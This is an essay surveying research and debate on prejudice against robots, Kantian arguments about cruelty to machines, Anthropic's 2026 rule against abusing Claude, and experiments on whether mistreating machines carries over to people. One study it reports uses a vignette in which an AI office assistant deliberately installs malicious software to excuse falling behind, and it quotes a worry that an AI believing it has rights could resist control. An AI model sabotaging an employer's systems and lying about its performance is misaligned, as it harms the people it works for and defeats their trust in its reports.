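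An accurate judge should change her opinion of a robot because of evidence, not because another opinion would suit her better. Some findings suggest that people do respond to evidence. In Study 4, participants who watched a professor argue that robots could have minds were more comfortable with robots afterwards, although participants in general found the opposing professor more convincing. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments in which 2,702 participants read about an AI described as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Calling it sentient increased moral consideration for AI more than calling it autonomous did, while calling it autonomous did more to make AI seem threatening. Simple hostility to anything that isn't human would make it hard to explain why the description mattered so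 much, so the participants' attitudes don't seem inflexible in Allport's sense.

Study 6 comes closest to showing that people judge by convenience, because a robot's job seems to have no bearing on what it can understand. But a participant could reason that nobody would build a mining robot with a fear of radiation. If Smids is right that a designer's purpose is good evidence about a robot's mind, then the robot's job is relevant. The kangaroo case is clearer, because calling an animal food gives no evidence about its nerves.

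A better experiment would tell participants that a factory built a thousand identical androids, then sent half to a mine and half to an office by lottery. The lottery gives no information about the androids' minds, so the accurate-judgement reply would fail if participants still thought that the miners understood less. The evidence against that reply would be stronger if the effect were larger among people whose electricity bills depended on the mine. If participants rated both groups the same, the result of Study 6 would look much more like a reasonable guess about design.

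### One AI's misconduct

People can also be unfair to a group by blaming all of its members for what one did. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) tested whether people do this to AIs. In the first experiment, 720 Americans read about an office assistant that was either a human or a chatbot. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloads malicious software onto the company's equipment as an excuse for falling behind, and many employees are scolded for poor performance. In the other, it follows the rules and installs ordinary software. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant and others of its type were to behave immorally.

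The sabotage raised the rating of chatbot assistants in general from 2.7 to 3.9, and of human assistants in general from 2.7 to 3.5. The two increases didn't differ significantly, so people blamed the whole group in both cases.

In the second experiment, with 684 participants, the researchers named the assistant Ezal and asked about AIs and humans in general. The sabotage raised the rating of AIs from 2.5 to 3.6 when Ezal was an AI, but the rating of humans barely changed when Ezal was human, from 4.05 to 4.15. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard. They suggest that people see AIs as much alike, as they often see members of out-groups.

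The double standard is in how far the ratings moved. Even after reading about the AI saboteur, participants considered AIs less likely than humans to behave badly. A fairly innocent explanation is that most adults have met thousands of people, so they learn very little from one more who behaves badly. They know much less about AIs and can learn more from a single example. AIs may also be more alike than humans are. If one copy of a program sabotages an office, it is sensible to worry about the other copies. But participants had no reason to think that Ezal was a copy of anything, and the worry hardly extends to every AI.

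Participants also rated how far AIs deserve moral concern, for instance whether people should treat them with respect. The AI's sabotage lowered this rating for AIs in general from 4.28 to 3.65, while the human's sabotage had no significant effect on the rating for humans. This result is harder to excuse than the previous one, because Ezal's conduct isn't evidence that other AIs matter less, even if it might be some evidence that they will misbehave. The shift is modest, but the governments in "The Second Renaissance" reason in the same way when they destroy a whole class of robots because one of them killed his owner.

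### Affirmative action for androids

If androids became victims of prejudice, people would have to ask what the androids were owed. American anti-discrimination law does not currently protect artificial entities. In *Affirmative Action for Androids*, Licon imagines a future in which humans have made androids as servants, recognised that they are persons, and freed them. He argues that employers might then have to favour androids, but only under certain conditions.

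Licon defends favoring an android over a human applicant only when the two are equally qualified, and he says that hardly anyone defends hiring a worse candidate. The androids must also have moral standing, which Licon thinks they would have if they were self-aware and could suffer, whatever they were made of. Finally, they must be at a disadvantage, either because the effects of past exclusion persist or because people still discriminate against them.

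Licon rejects the suggestion that tossing a coin would be fairer. He argues that a coin toss is fair only if the two candidates are on an equal footing in every other relevant respect, and they aren't if one of them had to overcome discrimination to get there. He adds a practical reason, which is that if Adrian and Brian look equally good on paper but Adrian faced more obstacles, Adrian is probably the better worker.

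This is plausible for an android that had to overcome obstacles to get into an accountancy course. It doesn't apply to one whose manufacturer installed its accountancy skills, since that android didn't have to overcome any to qualify. So an employer would need to know the android's history, not just that it is an android.

Licon expects humans to discriminate against androids because they will fear that androids are cleverer and will find their gaze and almost-human faces unnerving. He thinks this distrust has such deep evolutionary roots that we may be unable to stop discriminating. Following Kant, he holds that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. But he thinks we can meet our obligations indirectly by adopting a policy that makes up for our bias.

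He is too quick to infer how people will act from how they feel. A manager who can't help feeling uneasy about androids may still be able to read their applications fairly. About a third of the participants in De Freitas's Study 5 showed no significant bias against the perfect robot to begin with. And if managers can't help discriminating, a tie-breaking rule will do little good, because they will mark the android down before they compare the candidates and will rarely find a tie. They would first need a way to assess applicants without knowing which were androids, and that alone would remove much of the bias.

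Finally, Licon argues that humans owe androids more because humans created them, as parents owe more to their own children. This is a good reason for manufacturers and former owners to pay compensation, but a weaker reason to pass over a human job applicant, who probably never made or owned an android and may have lost his previous job to one.

The case for redress also depends on the android's history. An android that spent thirty years as someone's property has a strong claim, while one built last week has lost nothing to past exclusion, though it may still face hostility at the interview. If the rule covered both, a manufacturer could produce ten thousand qualified applicants in a month, each preferred over any equally qualified human. An unemployed human could object to that without being prejudiced against androids.

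## Does cruelty to a machine corrupt the person who is cruel?

Immanuel Kant believed that people owe nothing to animals but still mustn't be cruel to them. He told his students that a man who has his dog shot because it is too old to work doesn't wrong the dog, but does damage the humane feelings he needs in dealing with other people. The argument looks useful for thinking about robots, because it condemns cruelty without requiring the victim to have moral status.

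Kant's rules for treating animals, collected in *Fellow Creatures* (Korsgaard 2004), are gentler than his theory suggests. He says we may kill animals, but quickly and painlessly, and not for sport. We may make them work, but no harder than we would have to work ourselves, and we should be grateful to them for it. Kant sometimes told his students how the philosopher Leibniz carefully put a worm back on its leaf after studying it.

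Kant argues that we have a duty not to be cruel to animals because cruelty dulls a person's "shared feeling of their suffering" and gradually uproots a disposition that helps him treat people well. He thinks we owe this duty to ourselves, though we mistake it for a duty to the animals. In his view, animals can't put anyone under an obligation, because only a being that can take part in making moral laws can do that. Strictly speaking, we don't owe the duty to the people we might otherwise hurt either.

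Applied to robots, the argument goes like this:

1. A humanlike robot reacts to abuse much as a person would, by flinching, crying out or begging.
2. Someone who regularly ignores or enjoys these reactions weakens the sympathy that restrains him from hurting people.
3. We have a duty not to weaken that sympathy in ourselves.
4. Therefore, we have a duty not to abuse humanlike robots, even if they feel nothing.

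*Reconsidering the Status of Animals in Kant's Ethics* (2004), a doctoral dissertation, makes two objections to Kant that also apply to robots. The first is that his claim about what cruelty does to people may be false. The second is that Kant considers the analogy between animals and humans a mistake, so he should tell us to stop making it instead of basing a duty on it. The second objection is stronger for robots, because somebody chose to make them resemble us. A manufacturer worried about the effect on its customers' characters could build a robot that doesn't scream. But people can't always ignore a resemblance, as Schwitzgebel found when he watched ASIMO dance.

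People who borrow Kant's argument may be making any of three claims.

| Claim | What is wrong with abusing the robot | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | It makes the abuser more likely to hurt people later | Abusers turn out to treat people no worse than others do |
| Character | It expresses cruelty, whatever happens later | The person has some other motive |
| Endorsement | It treats the real abuse that it imitates as acceptable | The setting gives the act a different meaning |

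### The causal claim

In 1960 the philosopher Michael Scriven suggested that questions about robots' feelings might one day lead to "Societies for the Prevention of Cruelty to Robots", as Harris records. Kate Darling, who studies law and robotics, proposed in 2012 that the law might protect some robots without first settling whether they have feelings. She meant social robots, which engineers build to interact with people as a companion or pet would. She argued that someone who gets used to mistreating a lifelike robot may become harsher to animals and people.

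David Levy, who wrote *Love and Sex with Robots*, argued in 2009 that adults who mistreat robots that seem conscious set children a bad example. In 2008, the computer ethicist Blay Whitby called on robot designers to decide how much violent or sexual abuse of a humanlike machine they would tolerate before censuring the user. He also asked whether it is acceptable for designers to try to make such abuse impossible.

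Whether abusing machines leads people to abuse each other is a question for experiments, much like the older question about violent games and pornography. *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots* (Sparrow, 2020) describes two camps that scorn each other. One, which includes many social psychologists, finds it obvious that the fantasies people enjoy influence what they do. The other, which includes many scholars of games, replies that violent media have had no clear effect on national crime rates. Sparrow advises even people who believe the causal claim to look for another argument, since this one persuades only those who already agree.

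He doubts that fantasy has no effect, though, because companies wouldn't spend so much on advertising if it had none. And roboticists who build robots to teach children expect the lessons to last after the robot has gone. This is a good reply to anyone who says that representations never influence us, but it doesn't show how large the influence is or what direction it takes. Even if an advertisement for chocolate makes people want chocolate, it doesn't follow that hitting a robot makes them want to hit their colleagues, and it might even calm them down.

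*Bladerunner, Westworld and sexbot suffering* (Middleton, 2017) raises the possibility, without endorsing it, that people would commit fewer assaults if they could satisfy their worst desires on robots. Anyone who objects to abusing robots only because it makes people crueler has to take this seriously, because if the abuse turned out to make people gentler, the same reasoning would recommend it.

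Theatre gives another reason for doubt. An actor playing Othello may smother Desdemona eight times a week, and nobody worries that he will hurt his wife. But the actor is working with a colleague and must make sure throughout the scene that she can breathe, whereas a man who beats a screaming robot isn't looking after anybody. If he is practising anything, it is carrying on when someone screams. Violent video games are a closer comparison, although the players only press buttons.

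In 2018 Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio argued that comparing robots with animals is misleading. Someone who beats a dog has to override a correct perception of its pain, while someone who beats a robot that feels nothing has only an illusion to override. We therefore can't use evidence about people who are cruel to animals to predict what abusing robots will do to anyone.

Practice can work even if the trainee knows the target is fake. Armies have recruits shoot at man-shaped targets because they expect it to prepare them to shoot people. But recruits know that this is what they are training for. The claim that cruelty to a machine makes a person crueler is least convincing for an adult who abuses a robot in private and never forgets it is a machine.

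### The character claim

Sparrow prefers to argue that abusing a robot can be wrong regardless of the consequences. He draws on virtue ethics, a tradition going back to Aristotle of judging actions by the character they express. In this tradition, thoughts, feelings and fantasies are part of a person's character. Suppose a man flies into a rage at a lifelike robot dog that cowers and yelps, and "kills" it with a baseball bat. Sparrow thinks we can criticise him without waiting to see how he treats his children, because only a cruel person would enjoy torturing a robot.

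Many onlookers seem to agree. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025) describes how people reacted to the abuse of different robots. When the robot looked like a spider, people argued about whether it was someone's property and whether it could feel. When it was a two-legged humanoid, they talked more about the abuser's character, and some feared that his cruelty would "spill over" to beings that can feel. One participant called it a moral failing to bully something that can't fight back. These answers mix the claim that cruelty to a robot shows bad character with the claim that it leads to cruelty to others. They are also evidence only of what people believe about abusers, and those beliefs may be wrong.

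The character claim also depends on motives. In 2015 the engineering company Boston Dynamics released a video of a man kicking Spot, a four-legged robot, to show how well it kept its balance. According to Sparrow, people have watched the video some 20 million times, and a striking number commented that they felt sorry for Spot or that the kick was cruel. But nothing suggests that the man thought Spot was in distress, let alone enjoyed it, so his kick need not have been cruel, even though it looked cruel.

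Sparrow holds that enjoying representations of unethical behaviour is itself unethical. This is far too broad, because it implies that many gentle people act unethically when they enjoy murder mysteries or shooting strangers in video games. Most of them probably enjoy the puzzle, the suspense or the winning, and would have as much fun if their opponents vanished painlessly. Sparrow's view is much more plausible about someone who enjoys a robot's screams and would be disappointed if it didn't scream.

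Sparrow doesn't think the argument works in reverse. He finds nothing admirable in someone who pats a robot dog every day, takes it for walks and speaks to it kindly. First, someone who bungles a murder is nearly as bad as a murderer, but someone who bungles a good deed earns much less credit than one who succeeds, especially if the plan never had a chance. Second, virtue takes practical wisdom, which includes knowing how the world works. A wise person directs kindness at creatures that can benefit from it, whereas cruelty needs no such understanding. Sparrow allows an exception for someone who honestly mistakes the robot for a real animal.

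The comparison with attempted murder fits only those robot abusers who believe their robot can feel. A man who sticks pins in a doll because he believes it will kill his neighbour is attempting murder, however hopelessly. But someone who knows that his robot feels nothing is only pretending to hurt it, and Sparrow still has to show that this pretence is vicious.

Coeckelbergh (2021), in *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?*, argues that vice requires knowledge just as virtue does, because nobody can deliberately do wrong without understanding what they are doing. He also asks how many false beliefs a person can hold before their kindness stops counting as virtuous. A woman might know that her robot is a machine but wrongly think it is intelligent, when somebody is operating it by remote control. It would be harsh to deny her all credit for her kindness because of that one mistake.

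Coeckelbergh suggests that people might practise kindness on robots to become kinder to humans later, even if the practice isn't real kindness. He has doubts about this, since he isn't sure anyone can draw a strict line between practising a virtue and exercising it. Massimiliano Cappuccio and his co-authors are more hopeful. In *Sympathy for Dolores*, named after an android in the television series *Westworld*, they deny that robots have rights but argue that we should give them some moral consideration because of the opportunities that relationships with them offer us.

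Coeckelbergh's best objection is that Sparrow treats consequences inconsistently. Sparrow condemns cruelty to a robot even though it does the robot no harm, yet he won't call kindness to a robot real because it does the robot no good. Sparrow can answer that cruelty may consist only of enjoying the thought of suffering, while kindness has to aim at somebody's benefit. But he agrees that virtue, like vice, is partly a matter of feeling. If laughing at a robot dog's yelps reveals something bad about a man, then wincing at them presumably reveals something good, though hardly enough to deserve praise.

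In another paper, Coeckelbergh asks whether we should treat a robotic teddy bear as Kant wanted us to treat the dog. He argues that such a robot can have indirect moral standing because of how we, as social, feeling, playing and doubting beings, relate to it. Doubt is a helpful addition to Kant's argument, because a man who isn't sure whether his robot feels anything and smashes it for fun anyway shows that he doesn't much care whether he hurts something.

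### The endorsement claim

Two of Sparrow's other examples depend on whom the robot resembles. In one, a man owns a white robot butler and a black one. He is always polite to the white one but swears at the black one and sometimes beats it viciously. In the other, a woman's former partner builds a robot that looks like her and sexually assaults it. Sparrow suspects that many people will call the butlers' owner racist, and he thinks the former partner does wrong even if the woman never finds out.

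The causal and character claims explain part of this. The butlers' owner may well mistreat Black people too, and he is probably racist already. But the woman also has a complaint of her own: her former partner has acted as if it would be fine to rape her, however he behaves in future and whatever sort of man he is. According to the endorsement claim, someone who acts out an abuse with approval treats the real abuse as acceptable, and the people who suffer it are entitled to object.

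A player of a violent game might argue that depicting a wrong doesn't mean endorsing it, just as an actor who plays a rapist doesn't endorse rape and a director who films a lynching to condemn it doesn't endorse lynching. The philosopher Stephanie Patridge has argued that this defence doesn't always work, because some images in video games have a social meaning that players can't set aside by insisting that it is only a game. A game about lynching would be a plausible example in a country with a history of lynching. Her point also explains why beating a black robot butler seems worse than shooting a robot soldier.

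The endorsement claim covers far fewer cases than Kant's argument. It gives no reason not to kick Spot, which doesn't represent anyone in particular. It is also weaker when nobody is watching, because a man alone in his cellar isn't telling anybody that assault is acceptable. A company that rents out humanlike robots for customers to assault does come close to telling them that.

Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk oppose robot rights in *Robot Rights?* (2020), but they also oppose treating robots as slaves. They compare the owner of a robot slave to the participants in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, who believed they were giving a screaming man electric shocks. The man was an actor and came to no harm, but some participants felt as though they had killed him, and learning the truth afterwards didn't always help. Birhane and van Dijk conclude that the only possible victim of robot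 slavery is the person who becomes a slave owner, or perhaps society at large if the practice spreads. However, Milgram deceived his participants, while people who own robots usually know they are machines, so the comparison works best for a robot so lifelike that its owner keeps forgetting it is one.

### William and the Flesh Fair

In the television series *Westworld*, which began in 2016, rich guests visit a Wild West theme park where they may do whatever they like to the android "hosts". William first comes as a mild young man with his future brother-in-law, Logan, who shoots hosts for fun. William treats the hosts considerately and falls in love with one, Dolores. When he loses her, he searches the whole park, killing hosts as he goes, and finds her back at the start of her daily routine with no memory of him. At the end of the first season, viewers learn that he grew into the Man in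 Black, the older guest who drags Dolores away screaming in the opening episode.

William's story can be read as support for either the causal claim or the character claim. The park seems to make a kind man cruel, but William says that it shows people who they really are, which is closer to the character claim. At home he is a philanthropist and, by his own account, has never been violent. His wife kills herself, and his daughter tells him that her mother had lived in terror of him. If she is right, William's cruelty seriously harmed his family without leading him to do anything that an experimenter could count. But losing Dolores might have embittered him even if he had never been violent in the park.

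In the second series, he kills his daughter because he has convinced himself that she is a host. A man who often shoots androids that look exactly like people may one day shoot a person by mistake, even if his sympathy for people is as strong as ever. Kant didn't have to consider this danger when he wrote about cruelty to animals, since nobody mistakes a child for a dog.

In Steven Spielberg's film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (2001), a crowd at a travelling show called the Flesh Fair cheers as the staff destroy unwanted robots, firing one from a cannon and pouring acid on others. The showman, Lord Johnson-Johnson, presents this as a celebration of human life. When he brings out David, an android boy designed to love a mother, David begs not to be burned. A woman in the crowd shouts that robots don't plead for their lives. Johnson-Johnson warns the spectators that David was built to disarm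 them, but they pelt the showman anyway.

Watching cruelty to robots has not simply hardened these spectators, because they are still merciful to anything they take for a child. But they have shown no mercy to robots with damaged faces, and they spare David partly because they mistake him for a human child. The endorsement claim fits the Flesh Fair better. The spectators have paid to hear that hating robots is a way of defending humanity, and the showman tells them so while acid destroys the robots.

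### The wrong reason

Dolores can suffer, so Kant's argument seems beside the point. It would be grotesque to tell her that William should have left her alone for the sake of his character. *Does Beast Suffering Count for Kant* (2014) describes the same objection to Kant's view of animals. If Kant is right, an animal's pain doesn't seem to count, and an owner's only reason not to mistreat a pet is that doing so might spoil his character and make him cruel to people.

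Defenders can reply that they offer the argument for machines that can't suffer, and that they would add a direct duty to any machine that can. This is a good answer for Darling or Sparrow, but it is harder for Kant to give, because he wants people to feel for an animal's suffering and also to believe that they owe the animal nothing.

Korsgaard thinks that Kant's own principles should have led him further. She agrees that animals can't make moral laws, but she thinks we still have duties to them. She argues that when we treat our own comfort and survival as worth pursuing, we value something that matters to us as animals, which commits us to valuing it in other animals too. Her argument would presumably protect Dolores, but it wouldn't protect a robot to which nothing matters.

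Our reason for forbidding cruelty to androids makes a practical difference when the abuser is a sadist whose character is already as bad as it can get. More cruelty won't corrupt him further, so Kant's reason for stopping him no longer applies. But if his android can feel, it needs protection from him more than from anyone else.

### "The Android and the Human"

Philip K. Dick worried about a different kind of corruption in "The Android and the Human", a speech he gave at a science fiction convention in Vancouver in 1972. He thought machines were coming to seem alive while some people were becoming more like machines. He used "android" for a person who is biologically human but has become mechanical and unfeeling. Such a person is obedient and, above all, predictable, and has let others turn him into a mere means to their ends.

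Dick imagines a man who shoots a robot and is surprised to see it weep and bleed. The dying robot shoots back and is surprised to see smoke rising from an electric pump where it had expected the man's heart. The man illustrates what Kant feared, because he has lost the feelings that should have stopped him from shooting something that weeps.

But Dick blames the pressure and surveillance of a police state, rather than cruelty to machines, for turning people into androids, and he puts his hope in young people who break its rules. A person could therefore become an android in his sense just by obeying orders, without meeting a robot. Milgram's participants were closer to being androids in this sense than William, who takes orders from nobody.

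### Anthropic's rule

Anthropic's rule against cruelty to Claude, announced on 8 October 2026, has set off a public version of this debate. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) mentions abusive behaviour towards its models alongside changes on influence operations, weapons and other subjects. Dellinger reports that the rule exempts ordinary frustration and "dark creative themes, or model testing and research". Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), the company can warn people who break its rules or suspend their access. But it will mainly enforce the rule through Claude's existing ability to end conversations with persistently abusive users, according to a company statement in Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?*.

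Anthropic gave Claude that ability in August 2025 out of concern for the model. Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* (2026) quotes the company as "highly uncertain" about Claude's moral status but willing to take precautions that require little effort in case the model has any welfare to protect. Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company, supported the new rule on similar grounds. Novak's *Elon Musk Has More Empathy for Robots Than Humans* (2026) reports that Musk wrote that cruelty to something that believes it is in pain is not OK. This condition is harder to meet than it sounds, since a program can output expressions of pain without believing anything.

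Several critics reject this concern outright. The A.V. Club's *Anthropic updates policies to outlaw "abusing" its imaginary friends* compares swearing at Claude to swearing at a malfunctioning toaster. Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, raised a more serious objection in a September essay, before the announcement. In a passage quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*, he argued that Anthropic is in effect training Claude to think it may be conscious, and that an AI that believes it has rights may be impossible to control. Shanklin (2026) reports in *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'* that the journalist Kat Tenbarge complained that AI was getting protection before women and minorities. Her complaint is a reason to protect women and minorities, but it doesn't show that the rule is bad.

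Novak is certain that AI can't feel pain, but he says that shouting obscenities at his television all day would affect him and the people around him, and could change how he treats others. Dellinger thinks discouraging antisocial behaviour might be a good idea, and finds it interesting that Anthropic seems to focus on the model instead of the user.

Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, has a different worry, that users' cruelty might corrupt the machine. He doesn't believe that language models are conscious, but he points out that they learn from their interactions with people, so abuse might produce worse models. This gives Anthropic a reason to keep abusive conversations out of its training data, which it could do without forbidding them. Levie also calls being nice to AI an easy Pascal's wager, after the argument that believing in God requires little sacrifice and might save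 you. He doesn't say whom this small precaution would benefit.

None of these people relies on the character claim, but it fits the wording of the rule well. Anthropic forbids cruelty that is sustained, needless and without any discernible purpose. That covers the man with the baseball bat but not the man who kicked Spot. The character claim is also a reply to the comparison with the toaster. A person who swears at a toaster is only losing his temper, which the rule exempts, but sustained cruelty even to a toaster would give his friends reason to worry about him.

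The endorsement claim fits badly. It would apply most clearly to a user who has Claude play a woman so that he can degrade her, but he could say that he was exploring a dark creative theme. Ending the conversation, which is the main means of enforcement, doesn't suit a rule about character either. It protects Claude from further abuse, if Claude can be harmed, but does little to improve the user.

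The exemption for research is easy to justify if the only concern is the user's character, since a researcher need not be cruel, but harder to justify if Claude might suffer. Kant opposed painful experiments on animals "for the sake of mere speculation" when researchers could reach the same end without them, and a company that takes its model's welfare seriously would need a similar limit on its own research.

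## Does behaviour towards machines carry over to people?

Carry-over is the transfer of habits or attitudes from dealings with machines to dealings with people. If cruelty to machines carries over, someone who torments a robot should treat people worse afterwards than he otherwise would. A good test would have some participants mistreat a robot and others treat it well, then observe how both groups behave towards people. Researchers have done very little of this. They know more about how people treat robots and what onlookers think of those who abuse them, but these findings don't show whether the abuse changes how anyone treats other people.

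### Shocks and hammers

In one version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, participants sat in the same room as the man they believed they were shocking, and 40 per cent still obeyed the experimenter all the way to 450 volts, the highest setting. In *Robot Abuse* (2005), Bartneck, Chioke and colleagues put a robot in the man's place. Their 20 participants, all students or employees of a technical university in Eindhoven, had to teach it pairs of words and give it a stronger shock after every mistake. As the voltage rose, the robot shook its arms harder and said things like "Please, please stop" and "My circuits cannot handle the voltage." The participants showed compassion for it, but all 20 went on to 450 volts.

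*Exploring the Abuse of Robots* (Bartneck and Hu, 2008) describes the same 20 people and concludes that we have fewer concerns about abusing robots than about abusing humans. That is surely true, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. It had no human victim, so the researchers compared Dutch participants in the 2000s with Milgram's American ones in the 1960s. Since all 20 reached the maximum, we also can't tell how much further they would have gone.

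Giving a robot 450 volts doesn't show that someone is callous. They may have thought, correctly, that the robot felt nothing, and they were following instructions.

For a second experiment, Bartneck and Hu bought cheap toy robots that crawl towards light. They adjusted the sensors so that some robots found the light easily and others kept veering to one side. Each of 25 students used a torch to play with a robot for three minutes, and then a computer announced that the robot wasn't intelligent enough. The experimenter handed the student a hammer and told them to kill the robot so that it couldn't pass on its genes to the next generation.

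The students hit the stupid robots about three times as often as the smart ones. They may have been more reluctant to kill a smart robot, but a reluctant person might either deliver one heavy blow to get it over with or give a series of timid taps. Bartneck and Hu had planned to measure how long people hesitated, but a faulty camera lost the sound for two thirds of the participants. They also say their groups were too small for solid conclusions.

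Several students disliked the task, and one commented, "I didn't like to kill the poor boy." Yet in the few usable videos, almost all the students giggled or laughed, as some of Milgram's participants had. Bartneck and Hu think they laughed to relieve the pressure of a dilemma. If so, someone who laughs while smashing a robot isn't necessarily enjoying it.

KAZU's *No Mercy For Robots* (2013) describes another of Bartneck's experiments, from 2007, in which people had to end a robot's life while it pleaded to survive. The woman with her hand on her android's switch is in almost exactly this situation. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* cites Bartneck's work as evidence that people are less willing to turn off a robot that is intelligent and agreeable, which suggests that they would be more willing to turn off a disagreeable android, even if it could feel.

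These experiments show that ordinary people will hurt a robot on request and that many feel uneasy about it. Kant's argument also requires the unease to wear off with practice and then to be missing when the victim is human. The experiments did not test this, because they did not bring participants back for later sessions or measure how they treated anyone afterwards.

### The robot in the shopping mall

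IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System* describes how researchers sent a remotely operated robot, Robovie 2, around a shopping complex in Osaka. When somebody stood in its way, it politely asked them to step aside, and if they didn't, it went in the opposite direction. Groups of unsupervised children repeatedly punched, kicked and shook it unprompted.

Tatsuya Nomura and his colleagues interviewed children who had bullied the robot, and over 13 days obtained usable answers from 23 of them, aged five to nine. Most had bullied it because they were curious about its reactions or because they enjoyed doing so. Improbable Research's *Little Kids versus (slightly bigger) Robots* (2015) quotes the researchers' definition of abuse, which includes "infringements on roles robots play", so a child could abuse the robot without hurting it. However, the interviews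 concentrated on serious cases that involved physical contact.

The children's opinions of the robot are more troubling than their reasons for mistreating it. Quartz's *A robot is bullied by children* reports that 74 per cent of them saw it as "human-like". Business Insider's *Japanese researchers watch as a gang of children beats up their robot* reports that half thought their actions were "stressful or painful" for the robot.

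These children attributed feelings to the robot and hit it anyway, and some may have hit it because they thought it would react. This is a problem for people who want robots to look more human, who often hope that the resemblance will make us kinder to them. But the researchers interviewed only children who had abused the robot. If most of the children who left it alone did so because they thought it could feel, that belief may still have prevented a lot of abuse. A five-year-old who has just kicked a robot may also say that it felt pain because the interviewer seems to expect that answer.

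The researchers then programmed the robot to escape. It classed anyone shorter than 1.4 metres as a child, used a statistical model to estimate when abuse was likely, and headed for taller people. Improbable Research quotes their report that this reduced the abuse. The children were less aggressive when they were alone or when adults were present, so it is risky to infer a child's character, or predict how he will treat his classmates, from one afternoon at the mall.

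### When onlookers blame the abuser

Adults who watch someone abuse a robot tend to take its side, even when the abuse is mild. In *This robot stinks!* (2017), Carlson, Lemmon and colleagues had small groups imagine they were shipwrecked and choose what to take in a lifeboat. A small humanoid robot or a computer with a similar face on its screen recorded their answers and got two of them wrong. In half the groups, an actor posing as a participant insulted it, for instance by calling it stupid. The 80 participants thought he had mistreated the robot, but not the computer.

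Participants also sympathised more with the robot and thought it more capable of emotion. However, the robot hid its face in its arm when it apologised, as if wiping away tears, which the computer couldn't do. Participants also knew much less about robots than about computers, so the robot's novelty may have contributed to the difference.

People can feel some sympathy for a device without a face. *‘Alexa, I feel for you!’* (2021) describes an online experiment in which 140 people watched a man talk to an Amazon Echo, a loudspeaker that answers questions. They felt more empathy with the device when he was rude to it. Whether he called it "Alexa" or "Computer" made no significant difference.

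People who sympathise with an abused robot may also condemn the abuser's character. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* and *Whether We Care, How We Reason* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examine when people condemn the abuser. Both papers report 201 participants, the same average age and the same videos, so they appear to be two analyses of one study. Each participant saw one of three robots, then rated how human it seemed and how angry and guilty the video made them feel.

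| Robot | What the video shows | Humanness | Anger | Guilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | A person tears off its legs one by one | 2.01 | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Two-legged | People laugh at it, kick it and push it over | 2.52 | 4.19 | 3.46 |
| Humanoid | People laugh at it, kick it, shove it and taunt it | 2.76 | 4.12 | 3.15 |

Both of the more humanlike robots made people significantly angrier than the spider did. People also felt clearly guiltier about the two-legged robot than about the spider, but the difference in guilt between the humanoid and the spider fell short of statistical significance. Software that analysed participants' faces through their webcams also detected the most anger in those who watched the two-legged robot. People found this robot the eeriest of the three, so an unsettling appearance evidently doesn't stop them from objecting when someone kicks a robot.

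Yang and colleagues also split participants into two halves by progressivism, which they measured as how much a person valued care and fairness minus how much that person valued loyalty, authority and purity. Most participants in both halves thought that how to treat the spider was up to its owner. One of the less progressive participants wrote, "Sure, you can do whatever you want to it. It's a robot." The more progressive participants were more likely to explain why morality didn't apply and to admit that they felt bad anyway.

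With the other two robots, both groups criticised the people in the video. A less progressive participant asked, "If you bully a machine, would you bully a child?" More progressive participants condemned the abusers more fiercely and discussed laws that sentient robots might need one day. About 40 per cent of the less progressive participants who saw these robots also supported some kind of legal protection. Moral outlook had no statistically significant effect on how much participants' reactions differed between robots, so the contrast between the two groups comes from their written comments.

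Yang and colleagues conclude that a robot's resemblance to humans determines whether people extend moral concern to it, but the videos don't quite support this. The people who attacked the two humanlike robots laughed while they did it and could have been enjoying themselves, whereas someone taking the legs off a spider robot could be testing whether it can still walk, as several participants assumed. A fairer comparison would show the same person laughing while he dismembered each robot. One participant in the spider group also appealed to character, worrying that mistreating a robot "opens the door for a human to depersonalize a living being."

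Some participants thought the abuse revealed a cruel character, and others thought it would create one. Taking the robot away from a man might protect his family if abusing it is making him cruel, but it will protect nobody if he was cruel already. Viewers can't tell which is true from a 35-second video.

### Shouting at the assistant

In 2019, Nathan Burton and James Gaskin of Brigham Young University found no link between how 274 adults treated digital assistants, such as Siri and Alexa, and how they treated other people. A link would have been hard to interpret, because some people are rude to everyone. Its absence is more informative, since practising rudeness on machines and having a nasty character should both produce a link. But telling Siri to set a timer without saying "please" isn't cruel, and a study of this size could easily miss a small effect.

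The psychologists Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano think that carry-over is real and that it depends on whether the user sees a mind in the machine. Their 2024 paper, *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence*, explains this in terms of schemas, the mental models we use to judge what to expect of something and how to deal with it. We have a schema for conscious beings, which we normally use for people. If a chatbot seems conscious, we apply the same schema to it, and we may then treat people in the ways we have got used to treating the chatbot. Guingrich and Graziano take no position on whether any AI is conscious, because their argument depends only on the user's impression.

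The user may not notice having this impression. In one experiment they cite, 469 people judged either a human or one of three social robots or programs, all named Ray. Their answers to standard puzzles about what Ray believed or intended often implied that the artificial Rays had minds, but those answers did not correlate with whether they said Ray had a mind. So a man who insists that his robot is only a machine may still be practising on something he partly sees as a person. This makes the theory harder to test, because a researcher can't find out which schema someone is using just by asking.

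Guingrich and Graziano compare two possible results of mistreating a machine. If it provides relief, someone who rants at a chatbot releases his anger and is gentler with his family. If it serves as practice, he learns that ranting has no bad consequences and starts doing it at home. The designer Michal Luria and her colleagues have proposed objects meant to provide relief, including a cushion that shakes harder the more sharp tools you stick in it and a humanlike bust that reacts to thrown knives.

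Research gives little support to the idea that venting relieves anger. Guingrich and Graziano cite studies in which venting made people more aggressive, and one in which writing an angry letter to the person responsible didn't reduce the anger. This is a good reason not to sell the knife-throwing bust as therapy. But most of these studies don't involve machines that seem conscious, and even if venting doesn't relieve anger, it doesn't follow that mistreating machines is practice for mistreating people. Ranting at a chatbot might have no lasting effect.

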